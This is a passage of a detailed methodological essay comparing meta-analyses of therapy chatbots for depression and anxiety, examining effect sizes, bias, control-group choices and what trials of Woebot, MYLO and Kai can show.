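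Leung and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbot therapy is "clinically beneficial and safe" for depressive symptoms in Asia. That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence allows, because their rating means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from 0.46.

Other teams have been more cautious. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for depression as low because of risk of bias, differences between trials and imprecision. Feng and colleagues judged 25 of their 31 trials to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty for most outcomes as low or very low. They warn that the true effect may be smaller than they report, since trials with negative results may have gone unpublished.

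### What exactly is unproven

"Unproven" can mean that chatbots don't work, that nobody knows how large their effect is, or that nobody knows what causes it. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different, but sceptics sometimes switch between them.

None of these reviewers claims that chatbots don't work. Gaffney and colleagues warn against concluding this from trials in which a chatbot failed to beat another treatment, because both treatments might help. To show that chatbots have no worthwhile effect, researchers would need sound trials with a narrow confidence interval around zero, and no review has found that for depression.

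*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average effect on anxiety of only 0.03, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.15 and no sign of inconsistency between trials. The interval excludes even a small effect of 0.2, though it accounts only for chance. But only eight of the review's ten trials measured anxiety. Gong and colleagues, who also reviewed CBT chatbots, had 25 trials that measured it and found an effect of 0.26. The claim that chatbots do nothing for anxiety is therefore defensible for some sets of trials but doubtful in general.

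The claim that the size of the effect is unknown has much better support. Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 for depression, which is about one and a half points on the PHQ-9. Bias could account for all of it if chatbot users, out of hope or gratitude, rated one or two of the nine symptoms one step lower than they otherwise would have. There is no proof that they did, but most trials provide no way to distinguish such a change in answers from a change in mood, because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

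A smaller bias would matter too. If only half of the 0.31 effect were real, the 1,200 extra recoveries in the earlier health service example would shrink to about 600. That might still justify a cheap program, but it would make the choice between a chatbot and a good leaflet much closer.

Researchers know least about what causes the effect. Gaffney and colleagues could not identify which components produced it because many programs mixed techniques from several kinds of therapy. An improvement might come from the CBT exercises, the conversation, a daily reminder to think about one's mood or the expectation of getting better. In the trials of MYLO and ELIZA, both groups felt better, perhaps because typing about a problem helps whatever the program replies, or perhaps because they would have improved without either program.

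A health service choosing a program should care which explanation is right, even though a user who feels better may not. If the exercises cause the improvement, a companion app without them may not help anyone. But if users improve because they expect to, the benefit may fade once the novelty has gone.

### The reply that low certainty is common

Defenders of chatbots can answer that psychological and digital treatments often get low ratings, and that health systems use them anyway. In Germany, for example, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe approved health apps, and statutory health insurance pays for them. A company can get an app listed provisionally on preliminary evidence, but the regulator removes it if the company does not then show that it benefits patients.

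Schmitz and colleagues reviewed the trials of the permanently listed apps for depression and generalized anxiety disorder. They found 19 RCTs with 4,078 participants and judged every trial to be at high risk of bias. Across 17 trials, the average effect on depression was 0.49, close to the chatbot figures, and the certainty was very low. At the six-month follow-up, the certainty was low, and the only reasons for lowering it were the lack of blinding and the high dropout, so these must have lowered the rating by two levels. At the end of treatment, inconsistency between trials lowered it by one more.

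It seems unfair to dismiss chatbots for evidence with the same rating as the evidence German insurers accept when they pay for an app. This argument has some force as policy, but it doesn't show that chatbots work, because weak evidence for apps doesn't make the evidence for chatbots any stronger. The two bodies of evidence also overlap, since 12 of the 19 German app trials tested Deprexis, the text-based program that Lau and colleagues counted as a chatbot in their review.

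Ratings from other fields support the reply for depression but not for anxiety. The comparison includes *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* (university students), *Comparative efficacy of digital health interventions for depression and anxiety symptoms* (adolescents and young adults), and *Internet-based exercise interventions for the treatment of depression and anxiety*.

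| Review | Treatment | Certainty for depression | Certainty for anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues | Chatbots | Low | Very low |
| Leung and colleagues | Chatbots in Asia | Very low | Very low |
| Huang and colleagues | Chatbots | Very low | – |
| Gong and colleagues | CBT chatbots | Low | Low |
| Schmitz and colleagues | German prescription apps | Very low | Very low |
| *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* | Various, for students | Low | Very low |
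| *Comparative efficacy of digital health interventions for depression and anxiety symptoms* | Digital, for young people | Low | Moderate |
| *Internet-based exercise interventions for the treatment of depression and anxiety* | Online exercise | Low | Moderate |

No treatment in the table has a rating above low for depression. Two kinds of digital treatment have a moderate rating for anxiety, so digital delivery doesn't automatically lead to a low rating.

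But a one-level difference between two reviews may come from differences between the raters. The exercise review lowered its rating by one level for concerns about bias, mainly the lack of blinding. Huang and colleagues did not lower theirs for bias, and they rated all 11 trials as low risk on outcome measurement even though participants filled in the PHQ-9 themselves. Feng and colleagues rated 16 of 31 trials as high risk on the same point, citing self-reported outcomes.

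Schmitz and colleagues argue that this weakness is unavoidable. People know whether they are using an app, they have to report their own depression, and a convincing sham is very hard to build because psychological treatment works partly through expectation. Schmitz and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to demand the blinding used in drug trials. But the bias still distorts the estimate, and they accept that it may lead researchers to overestimate the benefit.

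Researchers can avoid other weaknesses by recruiting more people, working harder to keep them in the trial, and publishing their analysis plans in advance. Of the 19 trials of German apps, Schmitz and colleagues single out one that provided both a protocol and a full statistical analysis plan.

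## Why reviews of similar trials reach different results

Better trials would make the averages more trustworthy, but reviewers would still disagree about the existing trials. In the summer of 2024, two teams published meta-analyses of similar evidence. *The therapeutic effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based chatbots* (Zhong et al., 2024) found an average effect on depression of 0.26 standard deviations, while *Self-Administered Interventions Based on Natural Language Processing Models* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Reategui-Rivera et al., 2024) found 0.82. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, these effects equal 1.3 and 4.1 points. Some teams find about as large an effect on anxiety as on depression, and others find no effect on anxiety.

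### How much the reviews overlap

Tieu and colleagues measured how far their 14 reviews drew on the same trials, using an index called the corrected covered area. They listed every trial once and marked each review that included it. The 14 reviews contained 107 different trials and 195 marks. If every review had included every trial, there would have been 107 × 14 = 1,498 marks. A trial's first mark is not a repeat, so the formula subtracts 107 from both numbers:

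CCA = (195 − 107) / (107 × 14 − 107) = 88 / 1,391 = 6.3%

By convention, 6% to 10% is moderate overlap and 11% or more is high. Overlap between individual pairs of reviews varied widely around the overall figure, from 0% to 44%. Some pairs could not have shared any trials because they covered different years. For example, Gaffney and colleagues covered studies from 2013 to 2018, while another of the 14 reviews covered 2021 to 2025.

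For two reviews, the overlap index is the number of trials they share divided by the number of different trials they include between them. If two reviews of 20 trials each shared 12, they would include 28 different trials, and the index would be about 43%. Together they would provide at most as much evidence as 1.4 separate reviews of that size.

When two reviews average mostly the same trials, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between their results, so the difference probably comes from how the teams did the reviews. For example, three of the reviews that Tieu and colleagues examined found an effect on depression but not on anxiety, and three found both. Two of the reviews that found both effects had a high overlap in trials with two of those that found only the effect on depression.

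### From 0.26 to 0.82

Zhong and colleagues included 18 trials with 3,477 participants, and their confidence interval for depression was 0.17 to 0.34. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues pooled 16 trials of depression with 1,516 participants and got an interval of 0.39 to 1.25, which does not overlap with the first.

One large trial accounts for part of the difference in results. Tieu and colleagues report that the trials in Zhong and colleagues' review had between 18 and 1,489 participants, and that one was Canadian. Sohn and colleagues list the largest as a Canadian test of Minder, an app for college students, in which participants were not selected for symptoms. That trial supplied 43% of the participants in Zhong and colleagues' review. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues included no Canadian trial because they finished searching in November 2023 and the Minder results came out in 2024.

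In trials of people not selected for symptoms, Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07. If Minder's effect was about that size, the other 17 trials in Zhong and colleagues' review would average roughly 0.40, weighted by number of participants. That would narrow the gap by about a quarter.

The rest seems to come from a few extreme results in the other review. Several trials had more than two groups, so Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues drew 23 comparisons from their 16 trials. They reported the effect on depression separately for each kind of control:

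| Control | Comparisons | g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist or no intervention | 7 | 0.27 | −0.09 to 0.62 | 68% |
| Usual treatment | 4 | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.38 | 0% |
| Information | 7 | 1.48 | 0.37 to 2.59 | 95% |
| Another conversational program | 5 | 1.51 | −0.16 to 3.19 | 97% |

Against a waitlist or usual treatment, the results look similar to Zhong and colleagues'. The larger effect comes entirely from the 12 comparisons with information or another conversational program, even though these should be harder to beat than a waitlist. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, the review of university students, the two trials that compared MYLO with another conversational program averaged −0.17, slightly in favor of the other program, with a wide interval.

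The spread of effects is also hard to believe. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.97, so the true effects would have a standard deviation of almost 1. That implies a prediction interval of roughly −1.3 to 2.9. If this were right, some chatbots would leave people more than a standard deviation worse off than the controls, while others would nearly eliminate depression. It is more likely that some of the numbers in the analysis were wrong.

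Huang and colleagues reported an effect of 3.3 for Woebot's first trial, where the real effect was around 0.5, which shows how easily this happens. But a single error of that size would not explain the result for information controls. Because the effects vary so much, the random-effects model gives each comparison nearly equal weight. If one of the seven were 3.3, the other six would still have to average almost 1.2 to produce the pooled result. Several comparisons must therefore have very large effects, whether from mistakes or from unusual trials.

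A random-effects model cannot correct a wrong number, though Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues call their results robust because they used one. They also rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. Zhong and colleagues' 0.26 may be somewhat low if Minder has a large weight in it, but it is a much better guide to a typical chatbot's effect than 0.82.

### Choices that move the average

Even reviewers who make no errors have to decide which trials to include. Many teams include only AI chatbots, but that category is loosely defined. For example, Huang and colleagues excluded decision-tree chatbots that cannot learn but included Woebot's first trial, although Woebot's creators describe the chatbot as following a decision tree.

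*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classified the Chinese chatbot XiaoE as generative and another, XiaoNan, as retrieval-based. Sohn and colleagues classified them the other way round. Incomplete trial reports are part of the reason. Seven of the 11 studies that Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues counted as AI-based did not specify which language-processing technique the program used.

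Review teams also disagree about who the participants were. All ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review are among the 39 in Sohn and colleagues' review, but the two teams describe the participants differently in five of them. In a trial of Woebot for women who had recently given birth, Yuan and colleagues list the women as clinically diagnosed, while Sohn and colleagues list them as a general postpartum population. One review describes health workers in Malawi as having raised symptoms, while the other calls them a nonclinical sample. Two teams that both limit their reviews to people with symptoms may therefore include different trials.

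After including a trial, reviewers must choose which of its results to use. Three of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review measured depression on two scales, so a reviewer could pick either. Some trials also measured symptoms more than once. The trial of XiaoE measured them after one week and again after a month, and Yuan and colleagues used only the result from the end of treatment.

Reviewers can also compare final scores or changes since the start. The invented trial from earlier, with 50 people in each group, ended with the groups 1.5 points apart and a standard deviation of 5, for a g of 0.30. If both groups started level, the difference in change is also 1.5 points. But changes often vary less than scores do, because people who start high tend to stay relatively high. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is

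5 × √[2 × (1 − 0.8)] = 3.2

and g becomes 0.47. The same trial, with the same people and the same benefit, now looks half as effective again. This choice can matter a great deal for one trial, but it probably explains little of the disagreement between the big reviews. He and colleagues, who used changes, and Sohn and colleagues, who used final scores, found almost the same average for depression.

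The weights a review gives its trials can matter more. Yuan and colleagues report an average effect on depression of 0.40. When they divided the same ten trials by type of chatbot, they got 0.25 for retrieval-based chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones. If the weights had stayed the same, the overall average would fall between those two figures. The widths of the intervals show that they used fixed-effect weights, which favor large trials, for the subgroups and random-effects weights for the main result.

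With fixed-effect weights throughout, the average effect for all ten trials would be about 0.26 instead of 0.40. The Malawi trial, by far the largest, had an effect of only 0.07 and would get around 37% of the weight instead of 15%. A random-effects model is more defensible when chatbots and participants vary this much, but here its higher average relies on small trials with large effects.

### The Hartung-Knapp adjustment

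Two review teams can also agree on the average effect but disagree about whether it is statistically significant. The usual random-effects confidence interval treats τ², the variance in true effects between trials, as if reviewers knew it exactly. When there are few trials or their results vary widely, the interval tends to be too narrow, so reviewers declare too many effects significant.

The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, usually shortened to Hartung-Knapp, makes two changes. In the usual method, the standard error depends only on the random-effects weights, w:

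SE = 1 / √(Σw)

The adjusted standard error also takes account of how far each trial's g actually lies from the pooled average, ḡ:

SE = √{ Σw(g − ḡ)² / [(k − 1) Σw] }

The second change replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of trials. The multiplier is 2.78 for five trials, 2.26 for 10 and 2.09 for 20.

The average of the five invented trials in the earlier table became nonsignificant because its confidence interval widened. Most of that widening came from the larger multiplier, since the standard error rose only from 0.127 to 0.134.

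A review of 20 trials of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, shows how the adjustment can change a result. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports an average effect on depression of 0.21, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.41. With the adjustment, the interval widened to −0.04 to 0.46.

Even if all 20 trials measured depression, the larger multiplier alone would have brought the lower end of the confidence interval only to about zero. The rest of the widening came from a larger standard error, because the results were more scattered than the usual method had allowed for.

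The adjustment made a significant result nonsignificant, although the average effect was still 0.21 and the evidence was the same. This review could therefore be counted either as one that found an effect or as one that didn't. The two intervals are similar, since both include effects close to zero and effects of around 0.4.

Some results remain statistically significant after the adjustment. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to their ten depression trials, the interval widened from 0.17–0.62 to 0.14–0.66. The adjustment may also explain why Huang and colleagues' P value does not match their interval, if the P value came from an unadjusted analysis.

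The adjustment widens an interval without moving its center, so it can explain why teams with similar averages sometimes reach different conclusions, but not why one team found an average of 0.26 and another 0.82.

### The disagreement over anxiety

Anxiety is where the verdicts conflict most, as five of the reviews show:

| Review | Anxiety trials | g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student review | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.60 | 2% |
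| Sohn and colleagues | 34 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 94% |
| Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues | 16 | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.43 | 64% |
| Zhong and colleagues | – | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.29 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | 0% |

Some of the conflict is only about whether an effect is statistically significant. Du, Ren and colleagues reported a significant effect of 0.28 on anxiety in an early version of their review. In the published version, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, they found no significant effect for either type of chatbot. But Tieu and colleagues give the average for language-model chatbots as 0.71, with an interval of −0.33 to 1.76, which is far too wide to show that the chatbots did nothing. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues report the effect of AI-based programs on anxiety as a significant 0.30 in the text of their paper and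 a nonsignificant 0.20 in the table.

Yuan and colleagues' result for anxiety differs in being both close to zero and fairly precise. Its confidence interval is about half as wide as the one for depression, so low statistical power doesn't explain the result, though they suggest that eight trials may have been too few to detect an effect.

The choice of trials better explains the difference. Sohn and colleagues analysed 34 trials, including all eight that Yuan and colleagues used for their anxiety result. If both teams took similar numbers from those eight, the other 26 must average about 0.36 to produce Sohn and colleagues' overall figure of 0.28. The two teams could therefore agree about every trial they share and still reach different results.

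The other 26 trials tested different kinds of programs, including Therabot, a diabetes coach, a program for attention problems and a chatbot that taught 927 Japanese women about fertility. Their results differed enormously (I² = 94%). Assuming equal-sized trials, as in the rough estimate for depression above, the prediction interval for anxiety would run from about −1 to 1.5. The average of 0.28 is therefore a poor guide to what any one of these programs would do.

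Yuan and colleagues' eight trials found similar effects, but similar results from a few trials are weak evidence that those trials represent the rest. The four comparisons in the student review are just as consistent, around an effect of 0.44, yet the two reviews' intervals do not overlap.

Yuan and colleagues may also have missed some eligible trials. Gong and colleagues found three times as many trials of CBT chatbots that measured anxiety, though some of the difference is because Yuan and colleagues excluded pilot studies. Yuan and colleagues found no more eligible trials when they searched again in August 2026, but Sohn and colleagues list a 2025 trial of a CBT chatbot for students with depressive symptoms that appears to meet Yuan and colleagues' criteria.

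A second explanation is that many participants had little anxiety to reduce. Yuan and colleagues found no more variation between the anxiety trials than chance would produce, so their model gave the most weight to the largest ones. Judging by the group sizes, the four trials that Sohn and colleagues classify as nonclinical had 82% of the weight, including about 42% for the Malawi trial alone.

This probably contributed to the result but can't fully explain it. The same eight trials show an effect on depression of a little over 0.2 when weighted in the same way, and most of their participants had not been selected for depression either. In Woebot's first trial, three quarters of participants scored in the severe range for anxiety at the start, yet after two weeks their GAD-7 scores were no better with Woebot than with the e-book.

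The third explanation is that developers built most of these programs to treat depression. Yuan and colleagues point out that CBT for depression relies on questioning negative thoughts and returning to rewarding activities, which a chatbot can teach fairly easily. CBT for anxiety often relies on exposure, in which people gradually face the things they fear, but only one of the ten programs in their review used it. They suggest that exposure is difficult for a chatbot to deliver safely because the program cannot detect how distressed the user is and adjust the pace.

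The reviews fit this explanation reasonably well. In reviews limited to CBT chatbots, the effect on anxiety is smaller than the effect on depression. Gong and colleagues found effects of 0.26 for anxiety and 0.55 for depression, and Yuan and colleagues found 0.03 and 0.40. A third such review, *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, covers 15 trials and reports a small to moderate effect on depression but no significant effect on generalized anxiety after a correction for publication bias. In the broader reviews by Sohn and colleagues and He and colleagues, the two effects are about equal.

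He and colleagues also found a larger effect on specific anxieties (0.47, interval 0.07 to 0.86) than on generalized anxiety, but the interval is too wide to establish that the difference is real. Tieu and colleagues report that virtual reality programs, which are well suited to exposure therapy, did best on specific anxieties.

Sohn and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. They compared chatbots aimed directly at depression or anxiety with chatbots with another main purpose, and found no significant difference. But they grouped chatbots for depression with those for anxiety, so the comparison could not show whether a chatbot designed for anxiety relieves it better than one designed for depression.

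## What the chatbots were compared with

Trials also differ in what the comparison group received, which changes what an average effect means. The same chatbot could show a large benefit over a waitlist, a modest one over a booklet and none over a therapist.

People who use a chatbot for a few weeks get time to reflect, a kind of regular attention, hope of getting better, exercises and conversation. The effect of anything the control group also gets cancels out when the groups are compared, so a trial can test only the elements that the control group lacks.

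| The control group gets | What both groups share | What could explain a better result with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A waitlist or nothing | Time passing, questionnaires | Anything about the chatbot, including attention and expectation, or disappointment at having to wait |
| A booklet or e-book | Time, information, some expectation of help | Exercises, conversation, reminders, more time spent |
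| A chatbot without the therapy | Time, attention, conversation, most of the expectation | The therapeutic content |
| A therapist | Time, attention, expectation, often the same techniques | Whatever the program does better than a person, such as being available at night |

Chatbots were compared more often with passive or information controls, which are easier to outperform, than with active ones. Across the 12 reviews that described their controls, Tieu and colleagues counted 57 passive, 50 information and 42 active controls. Only 13 of the active controls were traditional therapy, and others were conversational programs such as ELIZA.

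The labels can also mislead. In a pilot trial of Woebot for teenagers, *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, everyone on the waitlist still received usual care for depression and anxiety from their primary care provider. In the two studies that Gaffney and colleagues list under "usual treatment", the term meant treatment for depression with a clinician in one and no treatment in the other.

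### How a waitlist can inflate the effect

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist can make the chatbot look more effective than it is. People on a waitlist have asked for help and been told to wait. They may be disappointed, and they may put off other things that could have helped, such as seeing a doctor or talking to a friend, because they expect treatment. Either response would leave the control group worse off than it would have been without the trial.

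*Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) examined trials of CBT for depression and found that people on waitlists did worse than people who simply got no treatment. A nocebo does harm because people expect it to. The comparison was largely indirect, between control groups from different trials, so other differences between those trials may have contributed to the result.

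One large chatbot trial shows how much a waitlist group can matter. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report on 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, a third of them used Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines exercises with open conversation. Another third attended group therapy, and the rest waited. A second paper on the same trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, covers 977 of the students and gives the average scores:

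| Group | PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 at 12 weeks | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waitlist | 7.91 | 8.90 | 7.50 | 8.66 |

Kai's users ended up 1.9 points better off on depression than the waitlist group, relative to where each group started. About half of that gap came from the waitlist group getting worse. The waitlisted students had all been willing to try either treatment, but they could not start one until after the final follow-up, about six months after they joined.

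This doesn't prove that waiting harmed them. Anxiety rose by almost the same amount in the group therapy arm, where nobody was waiting, so something outside the trial may have made life harder for everyone. The researchers note that students in Israel live with chronic exposure to conflict. If an outside cause raised anxiety, Kai protected its users from that rise, and the full difference between the Kai and waitlist groups counts as a benefit. The cause is harder to determine for depression, which worsened only in the waitlist group. A fourth group of students who were not expecting treatment would have helped to show whether waiting or outside events were responsible, though such a group is hard to recruit.

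The favorable first result for Therabot also came from a comparison with a waitlist. Subtracting a standard amount would not correct such results, because the size of any waitlist effect probably depends on how long people wait, how much they wanted the treatment and what other help they can get in the meantime.

### Woebot against an e-book

Woebot's first trial used a somewhat stronger comparison, because both groups had something to do and some reason to expect it to help. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media site. They gave 34 of them up to 20 sessions with Woebot over two weeks and directed the other 36 to the e-book on depression.

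The scoping review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that depression fell 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot than in the comparison group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but the standard formula for a trial of this size gives a confidence interval from about zero to 0.9, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. The benefit did not extend to anxiety.

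The comparison with an e-book also leaves open what helped. People used Woebot about 12 times on average in the two weeks, according to Gaffney and colleagues, while a person can read an e-book once or not at all. Woebot taught CBT exercises, and the e-book mainly gave information about depression. The two groups therefore differed in content, format and probably time spent. To find out whether conversation itself helps, researchers would have to give both groups the same exercises, one group through a chat and the other as text, with equally frequent reminders.

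A good CBT workbook might help people who finish it nearly as much as a chatbot does, if the chatbot's benefit came from the exercises. If the benefit came from the daily messages, a service could send reminders to people who have the workbook.

### MYLO against ELIZA

Both trials of MYLO come much closer to isolating the effect of the therapeutic content, because the control groups also talked to a program. MYLO draws on the method of levels, a therapy in which the therapist asks questions that help people notice conflicts between their goals. People in both groups typed about a problem and got replies, so time, attention and putting the problem into words should be about equal.

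Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues ran the first trial, a pilot with students at the University of Manchester, in 2014. Bird, Mansell and colleagues ran a web-based trial of 171 people in 2018. Participants in each trial had one session, which lasted about 19 minutes on average in the pilot and 13 minutes in the larger trial.

A 2026 review of university students by Shao, Chen and colleagues, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, pooled these two trials separately from trials with weaker controls:

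| Control | Outcome | Comparisons | g | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive or low-intensity | Depression | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.56 | Low |
| | Anxiety | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.60 | Low |
| Another conversational program | Depression | 2 | −0.17 | −0.91 to 0.58 | Very low |
| | Anxiety | 2 | −0.19 | −0.94 to 0.56 | Very low |

Shao and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's apparent effect depends on how demanding the control is. They do not go as far as saying that the benefit disappears when the control group also has something to talk to, though it may look that way at first. They point out that an advantage over a waitlist may include the effects of attention, hope, novelty and closer mood monitoring, as well as any effect of the therapy.

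The figure of 0.41 has a narrower basis than its label suggests. All three depression comparisons behind it used waitlists. One of these, the Kai trial, had roughly two thirds of the participants and by itself shows an effect of about 0.4, so the average depends largely on a single trial in which the waitlist group got worse.

The comparison with ELIZA is also weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the trials tested a single 13-minute conversation, which is very little therapy. Participants then filled in the DASS, a questionnaire about the past week, and a short chat can hardly change how the past week went. MYLO did better in both trials on ratings of whether the problem felt resolved, which were better suited to a single session. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether therapeutic content matters over several weeks.

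The intervals, however, overstate the role of chance. Shao and colleagues used the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which with only two trials multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. A trial of 171 people would ordinarily have an interval of about 0.3 on either side of its result. An interval of that width around −0.17 would exclude even a small advantage for MYLO on depression. The usual method gives intervals that are too narrow with so few trials, but two trials with such similar results are somewhat more informative than an interval from −0.91 to 0.58 implies.

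Two of the trials that Shao and colleagues list compared a chatbot with more than one control group. A Chinese trial compared the CBT chatbot XiaoE with both an e-book and a general chatbot. Shao and colleagues left it out of the pooled analysis because it reported adjusted averages without the raw spread of scores. A Japanese trial had four groups, including a waitlist and a group that only chatted, and they pooled only the comparison with the waitlist. Designs like these are especially useful because they compare one chatbot with several controls among the same kind of people, so a service can see how much of the benefit remains when the control group also chats.

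Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues pooled five comparisons with other conversational programs, but the result was one of their implausibly large averages. There is no trustworthy average yet for how much more a therapy chatbot helps than a program that simply chats.

### Why the reviews show no clear effect of the control

If the control matters this much, trials with waitlists should on average show larger effects than trials with active controls. Sohn and colleagues tested this by dividing their trials into three groups by type of control: waitlist or assessment only, information or attention, and another active intervention. The effect on depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

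The test had little power to detect a difference between waitlists and active controls, so its result doesn't show that chatbots do as well against demanding controls as against waitlists. If 20 of the 38 depression trials used a waitlist and 10 used an active control, the difference between the average effects in the two sets of trials would have a standard error of about 0.16, given about 195 people in the average trial and true effects that vary as widely as Sohn and colleagues' figures imply. The difference would have to exceed 0.32 to be statistically significant, which is more than the average effect of 0.31. The true difference would need to be around 0.46 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

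Chatbots could therefore have an effect of 0.4 against waitlists and 0.1 against active controls, and this test would usually miss the difference. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between short and long programs, but they warn that this reflects too little evidence to confirm an effect of duration and does not show that the programs are equivalent. The same caution applies to their comparison of control types.

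A second difficulty is that trials with different controls also differ in other ways. The larger MYLO trial counts as having an active control, but it also tested only a single session, with students who had not been selected for symptoms. Trials of people with a diagnosis tend to show larger effects, so if more of those trials used active controls, that would hide any effect of the type of control.

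Comparing several controls within one trial avoids this problem. In the Kai trial, the chatbot's advantage on depression was 1.9 points over the waitlist (interval 1.3 to 2.6) but only 0.65 points over group therapy (0.01 to 1.3). The advantage was two thirds smaller against group therapy, even though the chatbot and questionnaire were the same and the students came from the same pool. Sohn and colleagues' subgroup test cannot outweigh this direct comparison, but the comparison comes from one trial, and a different active control might have reduced the advantage by more or less.

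For anxiety, the choice of control made no difference, because the students in group therapy did no better than those on the waitlist. Kai's users did 2.1 points better than either group. A control counts as "active" if people receive an intervention, whether or not it works.

### Trials against human support

Few trials have compared a chatbot with a person. Du and colleagues found four among their 15 studies, counting any psychological intervention by a counselor, doctor or nurse as the human comparison. Three of the four tested language-model chatbots and measured anxiety. Their average effect was large, at 0.95 in favor of the chatbot, but the interval runs from −2.22 to 4.12, so chatbots could be much worse or much better than people at reducing anxiety.

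Du and colleagues also report that health care staff directly delivered the interventions in those three studies. The chatbot groups may therefore have had human contact too, in which case the studies would not show how well a chatbot works on its own. Too few studies of scripted chatbots had human controls to calculate a meaningful interval for either depression or anxiety.

The Kai trial is much larger than these and has the best result for a chatbot against human support. Licensed clinical psychologists led the therapy groups, which met for 90 minutes a week. Students attended 10 of the 12 sessions on average, or about 15 hours. Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week with the program, or roughly 16 hours in total. Much more time in treatment therefore can't explain Kai's large advantage on anxiety.

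Each group had about 20 members, so an equal share of speaking time would have been less than five minutes each per session. Kai, by contrast, adapted its exercises to each student and answered whenever they felt anxious. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in access and personalization could explain part of the result.

The more serious doubt is whether the group therapy was effective. Among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57% of Kai's users fell below that level, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waitlist. If 12 weeks with a psychologist did almost nothing for anxiety, Kai's advantage over group therapy is not very impressive. Therapy in a large group on a university campus is also very different from individual CBT with an experienced therapist. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in *Psychiatric News*,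 quotes the investigators as writing that conversational AI is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

### The claim that chatbots match therapists

According to Tieu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues concluded in their 2024 review of 18 trials that chatbots reduce depression about as well as face-to-face therapy over four to eight weeks. If that were right, a health service could offer a chatbot to people who now wait months for an appointment and expect similar results.

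Tieu and colleagues list the controls in the 18 trials as five waitlists, two groups with no treatment, two with usual treatment, seven with books or other information, one with virtual reality therapy and one with a daily rating of emotions. None is listed as face-to-face therapy, so the comparison with therapists must come from outside these trials, presumably from the effect sizes that other researchers have reported for therapists.

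Similar effect sizes from separate trials do not show that two treatments work equally well, because each effect size is relative to that trial's control group. Suppose a chatbot beats a waitlist by 0.5 and a therapist beats usual care from a family doctor by 0.5. If usual care is 0.3 better than a waitlist, the therapist is 0.8 better than a waitlist, compared with 0.5 for the chatbot.

The patients may also differ. People in therapy trials often have a diagnosis, while many people in chatbot trials have mild symptoms or none. This difference could make chatbots look worse than they are. Overall, the comparison could be biased in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the averages.

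A fair comparison of a chatbot with a therapist needs a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or the therapist and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in outcomes. The chatbot is non-inferior if even the end of the interval least favorable to it lies within the margin. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority.

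The margin must be smaller than the therapy's benefit, or a program with no benefit could pass. A smaller margin requires more people. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of success if the two treatments were equally effective.

Researchers must also run a non-inferiority trial more carefully than a test against a waitlist. If many people drop out or skip sessions, the two groups tend to look alike, which makes it easier for a non-inferiority trial to succeed, though it would make success harder in an ordinary trial. So researchers usually analyze everyone they randomized and, separately, those who followed the treatment.

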